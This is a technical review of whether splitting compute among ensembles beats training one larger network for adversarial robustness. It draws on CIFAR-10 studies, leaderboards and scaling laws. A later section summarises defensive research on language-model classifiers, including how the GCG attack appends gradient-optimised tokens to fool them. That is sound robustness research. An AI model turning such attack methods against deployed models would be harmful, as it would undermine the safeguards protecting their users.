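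A hundred test images were enough to expose a 50-point error in one defence, but they could not reliably show the expected lead of about 5 points. If attacks on 20% of the images fool only one of the two classifiers, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2/n), or 4.5 points with 100 images, 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.4 with all 10,000. Each classifier also needs several training runs, with every result published.

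## Have later experiments confirmed the advantage over a larger network?

The closest later test did not confirm the advantage. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 networks jointly on CIFAR-10 and found them slightly less robust than one ResNet-152 with about the same number of parameters. Five ResNet-18s trained one after another were more robust than the ResNet-152, but about half of the difference came from a different loss function.

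### Five small networks against one deep one

The five ResNet-18s have 55.9 million parameters in total, and the ResNet-152 has 58.2 million, 4% more. Zhang and colleagues trained both with plain adversarial training, using ten attack steps, and tested them with 20-step PGD at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. For every classifier, they report the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.

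| Classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 82.06% | 50.95% |
| One ResNet-18 with the margin loss | 11.2 million | 81.13% | 51.86% |
| Five ResNet-18s, trained jointly | 55.9 million | 82.61% | 51.73% |
| One ResNet-152 | 58.2 million | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| Five ResNet-18s, trained in sequence with the margin loss | 55.9 million | 86.16% | 54.42% |

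The jointly trained ensemble scored 0.8 points higher than a single member, using five times the computation, but 0.6 points lower than the larger network. In 2018, the jointly trained pair scored 7 or more points higher than a single member and 5 points higher than the wide network.

Differences this small can still be real, because repeated runs of one small network seem to differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The paper's appendix lists four variants of an older boosting method that all begin with plain adversarial training of one ResNet-18, and their robust accuracy after that stage ranges from 50.95% to 51.05%. The larger models have only one result each, and their runs could vary more.

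The ResNet-152 and the ensemble of five ResNet-18s match in parameters but not in computation, because the ResNet-152 uses a different kind of block. Counting its layers gives about 7.4 billion FLOPs per prediction, compared with 5.6 billion for the ensemble. A single network with the same FLOPs as the ensemble would have been smaller and might have lost the 0.6-point lead.

### Training the members in sequence

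The sequential method, MRBoost, works as follows:

1. Train one ResNet-18 adversarially for 100 epochs, then freeze its weights.
2. Create the next member as a copy of the previous one.
3. For each batch, run ten PGD steps against the summed logits of all members so far, including the new one.
4. Run the new member alone on the attacked images, compute its own loss, and update only its weights.
5. After 100 epochs of steps 3 and 4, freeze the new member and return to step 2, until there are five.

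The finished ensemble averages the members' logits. Step 3 concentrates the new member's training on perturbations that still fool the group. Zhang and colleagues first designed the attack to use only the earlier members, but found that training was more stable and converged faster when the attack also included the new one.

Robust accuracy was 51.9% with one member, 53.0% with two, 53.6% with three, 54.3% with four and 54.4% with five, so the fifth member added less than 0.2 points. When each new member started with random weights instead of copied ones, robust accuracy was 54.1%.

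The method takes its name from the margin, which is the ensemble's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. Zhang and colleagues try to maximise the smallest margin over all training images and all permitted perturbations. They prove that the resulting ensemble classifies every training image correctly under attack if, however the attacked examples are weighted, some available network does slightly better than chance on them. They also prove that no other boosting method can guarantee this under a weaker condition.

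The proofs have little bearing on an ensemble of five. The bound on how far the ensemble falls short of the best margin shrinks with the square root of the number of members. For CIFAR-10 at the usual limit, the ensemble would need hundreds of millions of members to bring the bound below 1, the largest possible margin. The practical algorithm also replaces several parts of the one in the proofs.

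### The margin loss

Ordinary cross-entropy asks only that the true class have a high probability. The margin loss adds a second term that pushes down the wrong classes. For logits z, true class y and wrong classes y′, it is:

margin loss = CE(z, y) + the average over y′ of CE(−z, y′)

Changing the sign of the logits reverses their ranking, so the second term is low when all the wrong classes have logits close to the lowest one. Suppose there are three classes and the true class has a logit of 2. If the wrong classes have logits of 1 and −3, cross-entropy is 0.32 and the second term is 2.02. If both have logits of −1, cross-entropy is 0.09 and the second term is 0.72. The gap between the true class and the highest wrong class is three times as large in the second case, and the margin loss falls much more than cross-entropy does.

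The new loss adds almost no training time (72 seconds per epoch instead of 71 for a ResNet-18). It raised the robust accuracy of one ResNet-18 from 50.95% to 51.86%, slightly higher than five networks trained jointly without it achieved. For a WRN-34-10, it raised accuracy from 54.1% to 55.4% under 20-step PGD and from 50.1% to 52.1% under AutoAttack.

### How much of the sequential lead comes from the loss?

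The comparison in the first table isn't quite fair to the ResNet-152, which trained on ordinary cross-entropy. The appendix helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the ensemble by including RobBoost, an earlier boosting algorithm by Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021) that uses cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues ran both algorithms in two ways, training each new member on either its own loss or the loss of the whole ensemble's output.

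| Loss function | The new member learns from | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The whole ensemble's loss | 82.78% | 53.28% |
| Cross-entropy | Its own loss | 85.81% | 52.52% |
| Margin loss | The whole ensemble's loss | 84.62% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | Its own loss | 86.16% | 54.42% |

*Five ResNet-18s, with each new member starting as a copy of the previous one.*

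With cross-entropy, the sequential ensemble's lead over the ResNet-152 falls from 2.1 points to between 0.2 and 1.0. It still beats the jointly trained ensemble of five by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Sequential training therefore seems to help, but it needs 2.7 times the training FLOPs of joint training and about twice those of the ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues argue that the larger models would not have benefited from longer training, but they cite another paper for this and did not test it on these models.

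The table also compares training ensemble members on a shared loss with training each on its own loss. With cross-entropy, the shared loss gave 0.8 points more robust accuracy and 3.0 points less clean accuracy. With the margin loss, individual losses gave higher robust and clean accuracy. So a shared loss is not always better, at least for members trained in sequence. The 2018 ensemble members were trained simultaneously, so these results do not establish where their advantage came from.

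A better single network could have reversed the paper's conclusion that boosting beats larger networks. The WRN-34-10 has about 46 million parameters, fewer than the five ResNet-18s. Trained with the margin loss, it was 55.4% accurate under the same attack, a point more than the sequential ensemble, and 0.6 points less accurate on clean images. When Zhang and colleagues combined the margin loss with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, the same architecture reached 58.4%.

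A layer-by-layer count gives about 13 billion FLOPs per prediction for the WRN-34-10, more than twice as many as for the ensemble. But training the WRN-34-10 with ten attack steps takes slightly fewer FLOPs than training the ensemble's five members in sequence. A defender with limited memory or training compute would therefore do better with the wide network, while one with limited compute per prediction might still prefer the ensemble.

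### Why do the two studies disagree?

The 2018 and 2022 experiments differ in almost every design choice:

| | Grefenstette and colleagues (2018) | Zhang and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ensemble | Two WRN-28-10s, 73 million parameters | Five ResNet-18s, 56 million parameters |
| Larger network | Same depth, 1.5 times wider | Much deeper, with different blocks |
| Averaging | Probabilities | Logits |
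| Training loss | Clean and attacked images | Attacked images only |
| Attack steps in training | 7 | 10 |
| Length of training | 1,280 epochs | 100 epochs |
| First cut in learning rate | Epoch 77 | Epoch 50 |
| Checkpoint | Best, with the end of training also given | Best |

Depth and width can explain only part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the ResNet-152 was a weak baseline, since the WRN-34-10 was 1.8 points more robust under plain adversarial training despite having fewer parameters. A wide baseline would have made joint training look worse. But the joint ensemble's gain over one member also fell, from at least 7 points to 0.8, and the design of the larger network has no effect on that gain.

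About 5 of the 8 points by which the gain shrank come from a stronger single network, and about 3 from a weaker ensemble. Against the sign-based attack that both studies used, the 2018 single network kept 46% accuracy after 500 steps, and the 2022 ResNet-18 kept 51% after 20 steps with less than a third of the parameters. The joint ensembles kept 55% in 2018 and 52% in 2022. The extra steps in the 2018 test matter little here, because accuracy had almost stopped falling by step 20.

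The training schedule is a likely reason for the better baseline. The 2018 networks trained for nearly thirteen times as long, on a schedule that may have lowered the single networks' peak accuracy. The 2022 schedule of 100 epochs may have been too short for the joint ensemble of five networks, because joint training fits ordinary images more slowly than independent training does.

Averaging logits could also have weakened the 2022 ensemble, because it corrects every member equally during training. The 2018 ensemble averaged probabilities, which favours members that are already right and may encourage them to specialise. However, averaged probabilities are harder to attack with ordinary PGD, so the 2018 advantage could be overstated by a few points.

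The effect of including a loss on clean images is harder to judge. A network that must fit clean and attacked images equally well may run short of capacity sooner, so it may gain more from a second ensemble member. The joint pair's higher clean accuracy in 2018 fits this idea, but neither study varied the clean loss separately.

The number of members is an unlikely cause. In 2018, four jointly trained members did about as well as two, and small members usually benefit more from joint training than large ones, which should have favoured the five ResNet-18s. The 2022 result shows that the advantage is not a general property of joint adversarial training, but it does not refute the 2018 measurement.

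### The comparison at equal FLOPs

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared efficiency more directly in 2023. They trained MRBoost ensembles of several small architectures and counted the FLOPs per prediction. All the networks, including the single ones, used the margin loss, so neither side had an advantage from the loss function. They tested the networks with a 20-step attack called ARC, again with a limit of 8/255.

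| Classifier | FLOPs per prediction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-20s, trained in sequence | 324 million | 76.96% | 46.34% |
| One MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 79.01% | 46.22% |
| Three MobileNetV1s, trained in sequence | 936 million | 79.79% | 49.39% |
| One ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 80.96% | 48.72% |

An ensemble of four ResNet-20s is about as robust as a single MobileNetV1, but the MobileNetV1 is 2 points more accurate on clean images. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that a developer can match the robustness and computation of such ensembles by training a larger network, which makes boosting "obsolete" for classifiers that must be both robust and efficient.

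The lower half of the table supports that conclusion less. Three MobileNetV1s were 0.7 points more robust than one ResNet-18 and needed about 15% fewer FLOPs, but they were 1.2 points less accurate on clean images. Across the two comparisons, ensembles and single networks were roughly equally robust, and single networks were slightly more accurate on clean images.

The winner also depends on whether the budget limits memory or training compute. Four ResNet-20s have about 1.1 million parameters in total, compared with about 3.2 million for a MobileNetV1, so the ensemble takes about a third of the memory to store. However, with ten attack steps, training the four ResNet-20s in sequence takes about 2.4 times the FLOPs of training the MobileNetV1. The networks also differ in design, and MobileNetV1 was designed to save FLOPs. The comparison is therefore useful to a developer who can choose any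 architecture, but it does not isolate the effect of dividing one design into several networks.

Sequential training still worked well in this stronger test. Going from one ResNet-18 to three raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points under ARC, from 48.7% to 52.2%, compared with 1.7 points under PGD in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Adding a fourth gave no further gain. Three ResNet-18s need 3.3 billion FLOPs, though, so a single network with the same compute is a better comparison than one ResNet-18.

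### Combining networks that are already robust

Whether combining existing robust networks helps depends heavily on how the ensemble reaches its decision. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compared summed logits with a majority vote. Its networks were trained with different methods, including plain adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images.

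| Three members | Decision rule | Best member's robust accuracy | Ensemble's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All TRADES | Summed logits | 54.1% | 56.4% |
| All TRADES | Majority vote | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| Plain, TRADES and MART | Summed logits | 54.9% | 51.9% |
| Plain, TRADES and MART | Majority vote | 54.9% | 57.3% |
| Best of 35 combinations | Majority vote | 57.6% | 59.8% |

*All figures are under versions of AutoAttack. The attacks on voting ensembles target one member at each step.*

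Summing the logits of three different networks gave a less robust classifier than using the best one alone, mostly because of the plainly trained network, which kept only 46.9% accuracy by itself. On images attacked through the summed logits, the TRADES and MART networks were still right about two thirds of the time, but the plain one was right only 48.8% of the time, and its confident mistakes outweighed the other two networks' correct answers.

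Voting gives a confident mistake no more weight than a hesitant one. A vote of three networks can fail only if the attack fools at least two of them, so its error rate cannot exceed half the sum of the members' error rates, whereas the limit for averaging is the whole sum. Replacing one of three TRADES networks with the weak network even raised the vote's robust accuracy from 54.9% to 56.0%, apparently because the weak network made different mistakes.

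Voting ensembles are difficult to test, however, because a vote has no gradient for an attack to follow. Devvrit and colleagues wrote an attack that, at each step, targets the least confident member that is still correct. It reduced the mixed vote's accuracy to 57.3%, while AutoAttack on the summed logits left it at 65.2%. A later attack might lower the figure further, and a drop of 2.5 points would erase the vote's lead over its best member. The vote also takes three times the computation of one member, but Devvrit and colleagues compared it with its members, not with a network three times as large.

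Deng and Mu's training method, iGAT, addresses the same problem of confident mistakes. Whenever the ensemble misclassifies an image, a penalty lowers the highest score any member gives any class, so one member is less able to overrule the others. Deng and Mu compared ensembles trained with iGAT to the same ensembles trained without it, so their results provide little evidence about whether an ensemble is the best use of the compute budget.

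Other recent work has the same limitation. Li and colleagues compared their collaborative training with other ensemble methods. In *Two is Better than One*, Jung and Song (2025) applied iGAT's penalty to an ensemble made by pruning one robust network in several ways. They report that the ensemble was more robust than earlier pruned networks on CIFAR-10. It is designed for devices too small for the original network, so a larger network is not an option. They also note that an ensemble becomes less robust as its members shrink, which counts against dividing a fixed budget into many small networks.

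Combining separately trained networks can fail badly when another network learns to use their outputs. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) gave a language model two vision encoders, networks that turn images into features the language model can process. They scored its photo captions using CIDEr, a measure on which higher scores mean greater similarity to human captions.

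| Vision encoders | Clean images | Attacked images, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (no adversarial training) | 126.5 | 8.4 |
| FARE (moderately robust) | 117.9 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-H (robust) | 108.4 | 72.7 |
| AdvXL-G (robust) | 110.4 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 49.3 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 77.1 |

Adding CLIP to the robust AdvXL-G destroyed nearly all of its robustness. Malik and colleagues conclude that the least robust encoder limits the whole system. On clean images, the model with both encoders performs almost exactly like the one with CLIP alone, so the robustness was probably lost because the language model learned to rely on CLIP, which gives it more useful features on those images. Malik and colleagues did not adversarially train the language model in this experiment, so nothing in its training discouraged that reliance.

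The limit is not absolute, since the two robust encoders together scored 1.5 points higher than the better one alone. But the pair did no better on questions about images, where its average accuracy under attack was 31.9%, compared with 32.1% for AdvXL-G alone. A larger encoder appears to have been a better use of computation. In another of the study's experiments, replacing a robust encoder with one about twice its size from the same family raised the caption score under attack from 81.0 to 87.8. The two experiments used different encoders and fine-tuning, so the sizes of the gains are only roughly comparable.

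## How much robustness does a larger single network buy?

The single networks in those comparisons were rarely the best possible within their budgets. On CIFAR-10, doubling the parameters of a fairly large robust network raises its accuracy under attack by half a percentage point to a little over one point. Training on more images can raise this accuracy much further without adding computation per prediction.

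### Why a robust network needs parameters

A theorem that Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) offers a reason why the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues failed to learn from attacked images. Suppose the training labels contain some noise, and a network with p parameters fits n images of d numbers each so closely that it has partly memorised the noise. Then, under fairly general assumptions about the data, its output must in some places change with the input at a rate of at least roughly:

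√( n × d / p )

A steep output is easier to attack because a small change to the image can change the output a lot. For CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million, so the minimum steepness is ten times higher for a network with 1.5 million parameters than for one with 154 million.

The bound also rises with the number of images, so a larger training set requires more parameters to allow the same smoothness. Because the bound is only a minimum, extra parameters make a smoother network possible but don't guarantee that training will find it. The bound depends on the total number of parameters, so it gives no reason to prefer one large network to a jointly trained ensemble of the same total size.

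In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), Wu, Chen and colleagues found that widening a network without changing the training loss improved its accuracy on clean images but made its answers less stable under attack. A network withstands an attack if it classifies the clean image correctly and keeps that answer when the image changes, so robust accuracy could stall or fall. They recommend giving the stability term in the loss more weight as the network gets wider. Grefenstette and colleagues (2018) used the same loss weights for their wide and narrow networks, so their wide network may not have been as robust as it could have been.

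### What larger networks have gained

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and lists a lower figure where a stronger attack has since produced one. Several research groups submitted the same method at two network sizes, which gives a rough measure of how much robustness a larger network adds. Each row below compares two entries from one paper.

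| Extra training images | Smaller network | Larger network | Times the parameters | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10, 57.30% | WRN-34-20, 58.09% | 4.0 | 0.4 points |
| None | WRN-34-10, 56.26% | WRN-70-16, 57.61% | 5.8 | 0.5 points |
| 1 million synthetic | WRN-28-10, 60.73% | WRN-70-16, 64.20% | 7.3 | 1.2 points |
| 100 million synthetic | WRN-28-10, 63.38% | WRN-70-16, 66.10% | 7.3 | 0.9 points |
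| 100 million synthetic | PreActResNet-18, 58.50% | WRN-28-10, 63.38% | 3.3 | 2.9 points |

*The last column divides the gain evenly over the doublings in parameters.*

Without extra images, doubling a network's size improved robustness by about half a point. With synthetic images from a generative model, doubling improved it by about a point for large networks and nearly three for a small one. The networks in the last row also differ in block design, so size may not account for all of that gain.

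The extra images improved robustness more than extra parameters did. The PreActResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, yet with 100 million synthetic images it was more robust than the WRN-70-16 and the WRN-34-20 in the first two rows, which have 267 million and 184 million parameters and were trained without extra images. The training recipes differ, but a network would not normally be expected to beat one 24 times its size.

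### What a robustness scaling law fits

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Seven versions of an image generator produced these images at different levels of quality.

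They then attacked the test images with 40 PGD steps and fitted the resulting loss. With the constants for images from their best generator, one of their three formulas is approximately:

loss = 0.56 + 6.7 / N^0.24 + 7.5 / D^0.23

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the training set grows, but neither change can bring the loss below 0.56. This is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, but it predicted robust accuracy well in these experiments. A fall of 0.01 in the loss went with a rise of about 0.75 points in robust accuracy.

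For a network with 79 million parameters, the size term is 0.085. Doubling the network shrinks that term by 15%, which lowers the loss by 0.013 and raises robust accuracy by about 1 point. The leaderboard shows a similar gain for large networks, but the formula is less reliable for small ones. When fitting it, Bartoldson and colleagues excluded networks with under 100 million parameters that had been trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest did worse than the formula predicted. Small networks therefore probably gain more from added parameters than the formula predicts.

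*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a steeper relationship, in which the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But that average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are not tailored to a particular network's weaknesses, so it is poor evidence about white-box attacks.

### Dividing the budget between network and images

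Training compute depends on the product of network size and training images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that it is close to:

FLOPs = 7,822 × N × D

The constant is far larger than the 6 used for language models because an adversarial training iteration takes as much arithmetic as 27 forward passes, and one forward pass of these networks takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter. A forward pass takes that many because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at many places in the image.

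With a fixed budget, a larger network must train on fewer images. The best split makes the formula's two shrinking terms about equal, so that an extra FLOP helps as much whether it goes to a larger network or to more images. Because the terms' exponents are almost the same, the network and the training set should both grow roughly with the square root of the budget. With ten times the compute, the network should be about three times as large and train on slightly more than three times as many images.

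When synthetic images are poor, more of any extra compute should go to enlarging the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that, with their worst generator, ten times the compute should go to a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images. Without a generator, longer training is even less useful because of robust overfitting.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the law against the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. According to the law, this network was too large for its training budget. They used the same budget to train a WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, on about 3.4 times as many images. The smaller network reached 71.59%, 0.9 points higher, and needed less than a third of the FLOPs per prediction.

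A larger run set a new record of 73.71% with a WRN-94-16, which has 366 million parameters. It used 500 million training examples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images, with one real image mixed in for every seven synthetic ones. The record network had 4.6 times as many parameters as the 79-million-parameter network, trained on more images, and scored 2.1 points higher.

Under the same law, a modest increase in training compute can buy a network that needs less compute for each prediction. Using a network half the best size for its budget, with enough extra images to keep the same loss, raises training compute by only about 10%. An ensemble of two instead doubles the compute for each prediction. A defender who expects to run the classifier many times therefore has good reason to try the smaller network and extra images before adding a second member.

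### Does compute buy less under attack?

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, were more pessimistic. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the Wide ResNet, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training, and whether the training set included a million synthetic images. They divided the range of training FLOPs into 19 intervals, took the most robust model in each, and fitted:

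robust accuracy = C × FLOPs^0.01

The exponent is so small that, at 57% accuracy, ten times the compute would add only about 1.3 points (between 0.7 and 2, allowing for the rounding of the exponent). Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra compute helps much less in adversarial training than in standard training. For standard training, they rely on growth rates that other researchers observed.

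The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a larger gain of about 3 points from ten times the compute, if it is divided optimally, starting at the scale of their 79-million-parameter network. The exponents differ more than the results do, because one describes the whole accuracy and the others describe only the part of the loss that can still shrink.

The remaining difference probably comes from the images. Debenedetti and colleagues had at most a million synthetic images, so they used much of their extra compute for repeated passes, more attack steps or larger networks. Their analysis supports this explanation. Synthetic data, the loss function and network size were the most useful predictors of robust accuracy, and size mattered more with synthetic data. Scaling was also better with synthetic images than without.

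Their estimate has another weakness. When they repeated an earlier group's recipe for a WRN-70-16, they got 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%, and they could not find the reason after checking the code and settings. Even their best model reached only 60.14%. If their pipeline hurt the largest networks more than the small ones, the fitted exponent is too low. The unexplained 3.7-point gap is also larger than the gain from a sevenfold increase in size in any of the leaderboard comparisons above.

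Neither study suggests that compute alone will solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula levels off at about 84% robust accuracy with the best synthetic images they had, and near 90% with perfect images. They estimate that getting close to that limit would take about 10^30 FLOPs, roughly a billion times what the record network used.

Some of the last 10 percentage points of robust accuracy may be unattainable. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. Their average accuracy is 90.5% if they are assumed to be right on every image that the network classified correctly. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer recognisably showed their labelled class, and in some the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. Excluding those 727 images raises the record network's robust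 accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study was small and the three people were not independent, but it suggests that a defender should not spend compute on the last few points on this benchmark.

### Do ensembles hold the record?

A single network, the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The competition has slowed. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models in this category, none published after 2024.

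*MeanSparse* (2024) briefly appeared to do better. It adds an operation before each activation function of an adversarially trained network to block small deviations of features from their average values. This raised the record network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack designed to account for the new operation then reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's score. Bunzel still lists it as the most robust model because *VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack column.

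The leaderboard contains three entries described as ensembles or built from several classifiers:

| Rank | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 6 | ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| 8 | ResNet-152, WRN-70-16 and a mixing network | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| 71 | Three ResNet-50s | 86.04% | 51.56% |

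*The entries ranked 1, 3 and 5 are single networks, shown for comparison.*

Unlike the 2018 pair, the two high-ranking ensembles aim to recover clean accuracy, so each combines a robust network with an accurate one that is not robust. Compared with a single WRN-70-16, they are about 2 points more accurate on clean images and 1 to 3 points less accurate under attack. That tradeoff could suit some defenders, since Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean images, nearly 6 points below the best ordinary classifier. But these ensembles are no evidence that several robust networks resist attacks better than one. The WRN-82-8 is more robust than either ensemble and has less than a third of the parameters of their robust member alone.

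On CIFAR-100, a single network again ranks first on RobustBench, with 42.66% robust accuracy. The best ensemble ranks third and is also a mixture of a robust and an ordinary classifier.

This is weaker evidence against joint training than it may seem, because nobody has entered a pair of large networks trained jointly on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The groups with enough compute to set a record used it to train one network, and their choice may reflect habit or convenience as much as any comparison of the two approaches.

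### The option missing from the 2018 experiment

The 2018 study trained every classifier on the same 50,000 images, using each one 1,280 times. A training run of the same length could now use 64 million different synthetic images instead. The only extra compute would be for generating the images. Debenedetti and colleagues don't count this because it is small compared with the compute for adversarial training, and because one set of images can be reused in many training runs.

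On RobustBench, a single WRN-28-10 trained on 20 million synthetic images has 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 2018 pair had 52% under a 500-step attack, which is usually an easier test. The synthetic images do not explain the whole 15-point lead, because the single network's training recipe also improved in other ways. But the lead is three times what joint training added over one wider network, and the single network needs half as much computation per prediction as the pair.

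The experiment could not have used generative models of this quality, which did not exist in 2018, but their absence limits what a defender can conclude from it now. With synthetic images available, a defender can spend extra training compute on a second network, a larger network, or a longer run on new images, and only the longer run does not increase the compute needed for each prediction.

An ensemble can also use synthetic images, but there are reasons to expect its advantage to shrink. New images reduce robust overfitting, which may have handicapped the single networks in 2018. They also increase the benefit of size, and a single large network can apply all its parameters to one set of features. The advantage might still survive, because more images make the task harder to fit, and joint training has tended to help networks that were short of capacity.

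A direct test would be to train two jointly attacked networks of about 40 million parameters each on the same synthetic images as the 79-million-parameter WRN-82-8, for the same number of iterations. This would take a manageable amount of compute by the standards of this field. If the pair beat 71.59% by more than about a point, it would gain more than doubling the single network's size does. If the gain were smaller, adding more images would remain the better use of compute.

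### Size and adversarial training in language models

The evidence above comes from small photographs, but *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied text classifiers. These were made from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The tasks included detecting spam and judging whether a film review was positive. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens (pieces of text) to the input and repeatedly uses gradients to choose better replacements for them.

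Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but each round took so much more compute that they used more FLOPs in total.

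*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the published data to measure this tradeoff. For eight Pythia models on the spam task, Canale calculated the compute needed to reduce GCG's success rate to 10%. The compute grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78), while the number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42. Doubling the model size therefore cut the examples needed by about a quarter but raised the compute by about half.

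Whether this favours large models depends on how much compute the defender has already spent on pretraining. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to size in this family, so the share needed for the defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. A developer who needs a large model anyway can defend it with a small fraction of its pretraining compute, but one who only needs a robust spam filter would use about 33 times as much compute to defend the 2.6-billion-parameter model as the 7.6-million-parameter one, for the same 10% target. The exponent is approximate because the training recipe changed with size. The smallest model had 60 rounds and the largest five, and the attack grew stronger over those rounds.

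An attacker can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of examples as the defender trained for longer. For every model size, doubling the defender's compute increased the compute the attacker needed by less than a factor of two. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and they suggest that a sufficiently large model might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, though no model in the study had reached that point.

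Larger models were also more robust to an attack they had not been trained on. After training on adversarial suffixes, they kept most of their robustness when the adversarial text appeared 90% of the way through the input, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the start, training on suffixes did not reliably protect models of any size.

### What adversarial training of a language model costs

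Searching for adversarial tokens takes a lot of compute, so many developers now use latent adversarial training instead. They perturb the model's internal activations, where ordinary PGD works, and train the model to withstand the perturbations. With eight PGD steps, the attack takes about two thirds of the training compute, close to its share in adversarial training on images.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* compares these methods on film reviews and adds a more efficient one. The new method builds the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of certain neurons removed, then trains only a small correction to the model's internal values.

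| Model | Token search | Latent training | Economical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750 (58%) | 167 (2%) | 140 (15%) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 331 (35%) | 66 (10%) | 39 (26%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 162 (19%) | 29 (14%) | 20 (33%) |

*Trillions of FLOPs per training step, with GCG's success rate after training in brackets.*

Latent training used far less compute than token search and left every model harder to fool. Token search might give better results with more rounds, but each step for the Llama model already took 22 times as much compute as with latent training.

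The lower-compute version saves 29.6% of the FLOPs on average but loses considerable robustness. A defender with limited compute might do better to use full latent training on a smaller model. Pythia-1.4B with full latent training was about as robust as Llama-3.1-8B with the lower-compute version, and used a fifth of the FLOPs per step. Qwen-2.5-3B with full latent training was more robust than that Llama model and used less than half the FLOPs per step. These are different model families on one easy task, so the comparison would not hold for work that needs a larger model's abilities.

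The attack used in training also can't be weakened much further without losing robustness. On Pythia-1.4B, removing a quarter of the neurons from the copy saved about 20% of the compute and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half raised it to 89%, because perturbations built on such a damaged copy no longer fooled the full model, and it learned little from them.

Extra computation at prediction time can also help a single model, without a second set of weights. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested whether models that take both images and text resist white-box attacks better when they do more computation before answering. A model whose image encoder had only light adversarial training gained little until the perturbation limit was lowered to 16/255. At that limit, even a model with no adversarial training benefited somewhat. Models with heavier adversarial training benefited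 under stronger attacks, so a defender who plans to use extra computation on every prediction should probably do adversarial training first.

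## When does splitting a budget among several models pay in ordinary training?

Theory on choosing between one large model and several small ones is much further along for ordinary training than for adversarial training. For one simple kind of model, theorists have proved that the large model is at least as good. The same is true in most experiments on ordinary neural networks. The main exception is language models trained repeatedly on the same text, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 may resemble that case.

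### A network with a frozen first layer

A random-feature model is a two-layer network in which only the last layer learns. Each of its N features is a simple function of the input, such as max(0, v·x), where v is a list of random numbers that never changes. The output is a weighted sum of the features. Training picks the weights w that minimise:

the sum over training examples of ( w·ψ(x) − y )² + λ‖w‖²

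Here ψ(x) is the list of feature values for input x. The second term, the ridge penalty, limits overfitting by discouraging large weights, and λ sets its strength. Weight decay does the same in neural networks. The minimisation has an exact solution, so theorists can calculate the error on new data. The model also approximates a real network whose weights hardly move during training.

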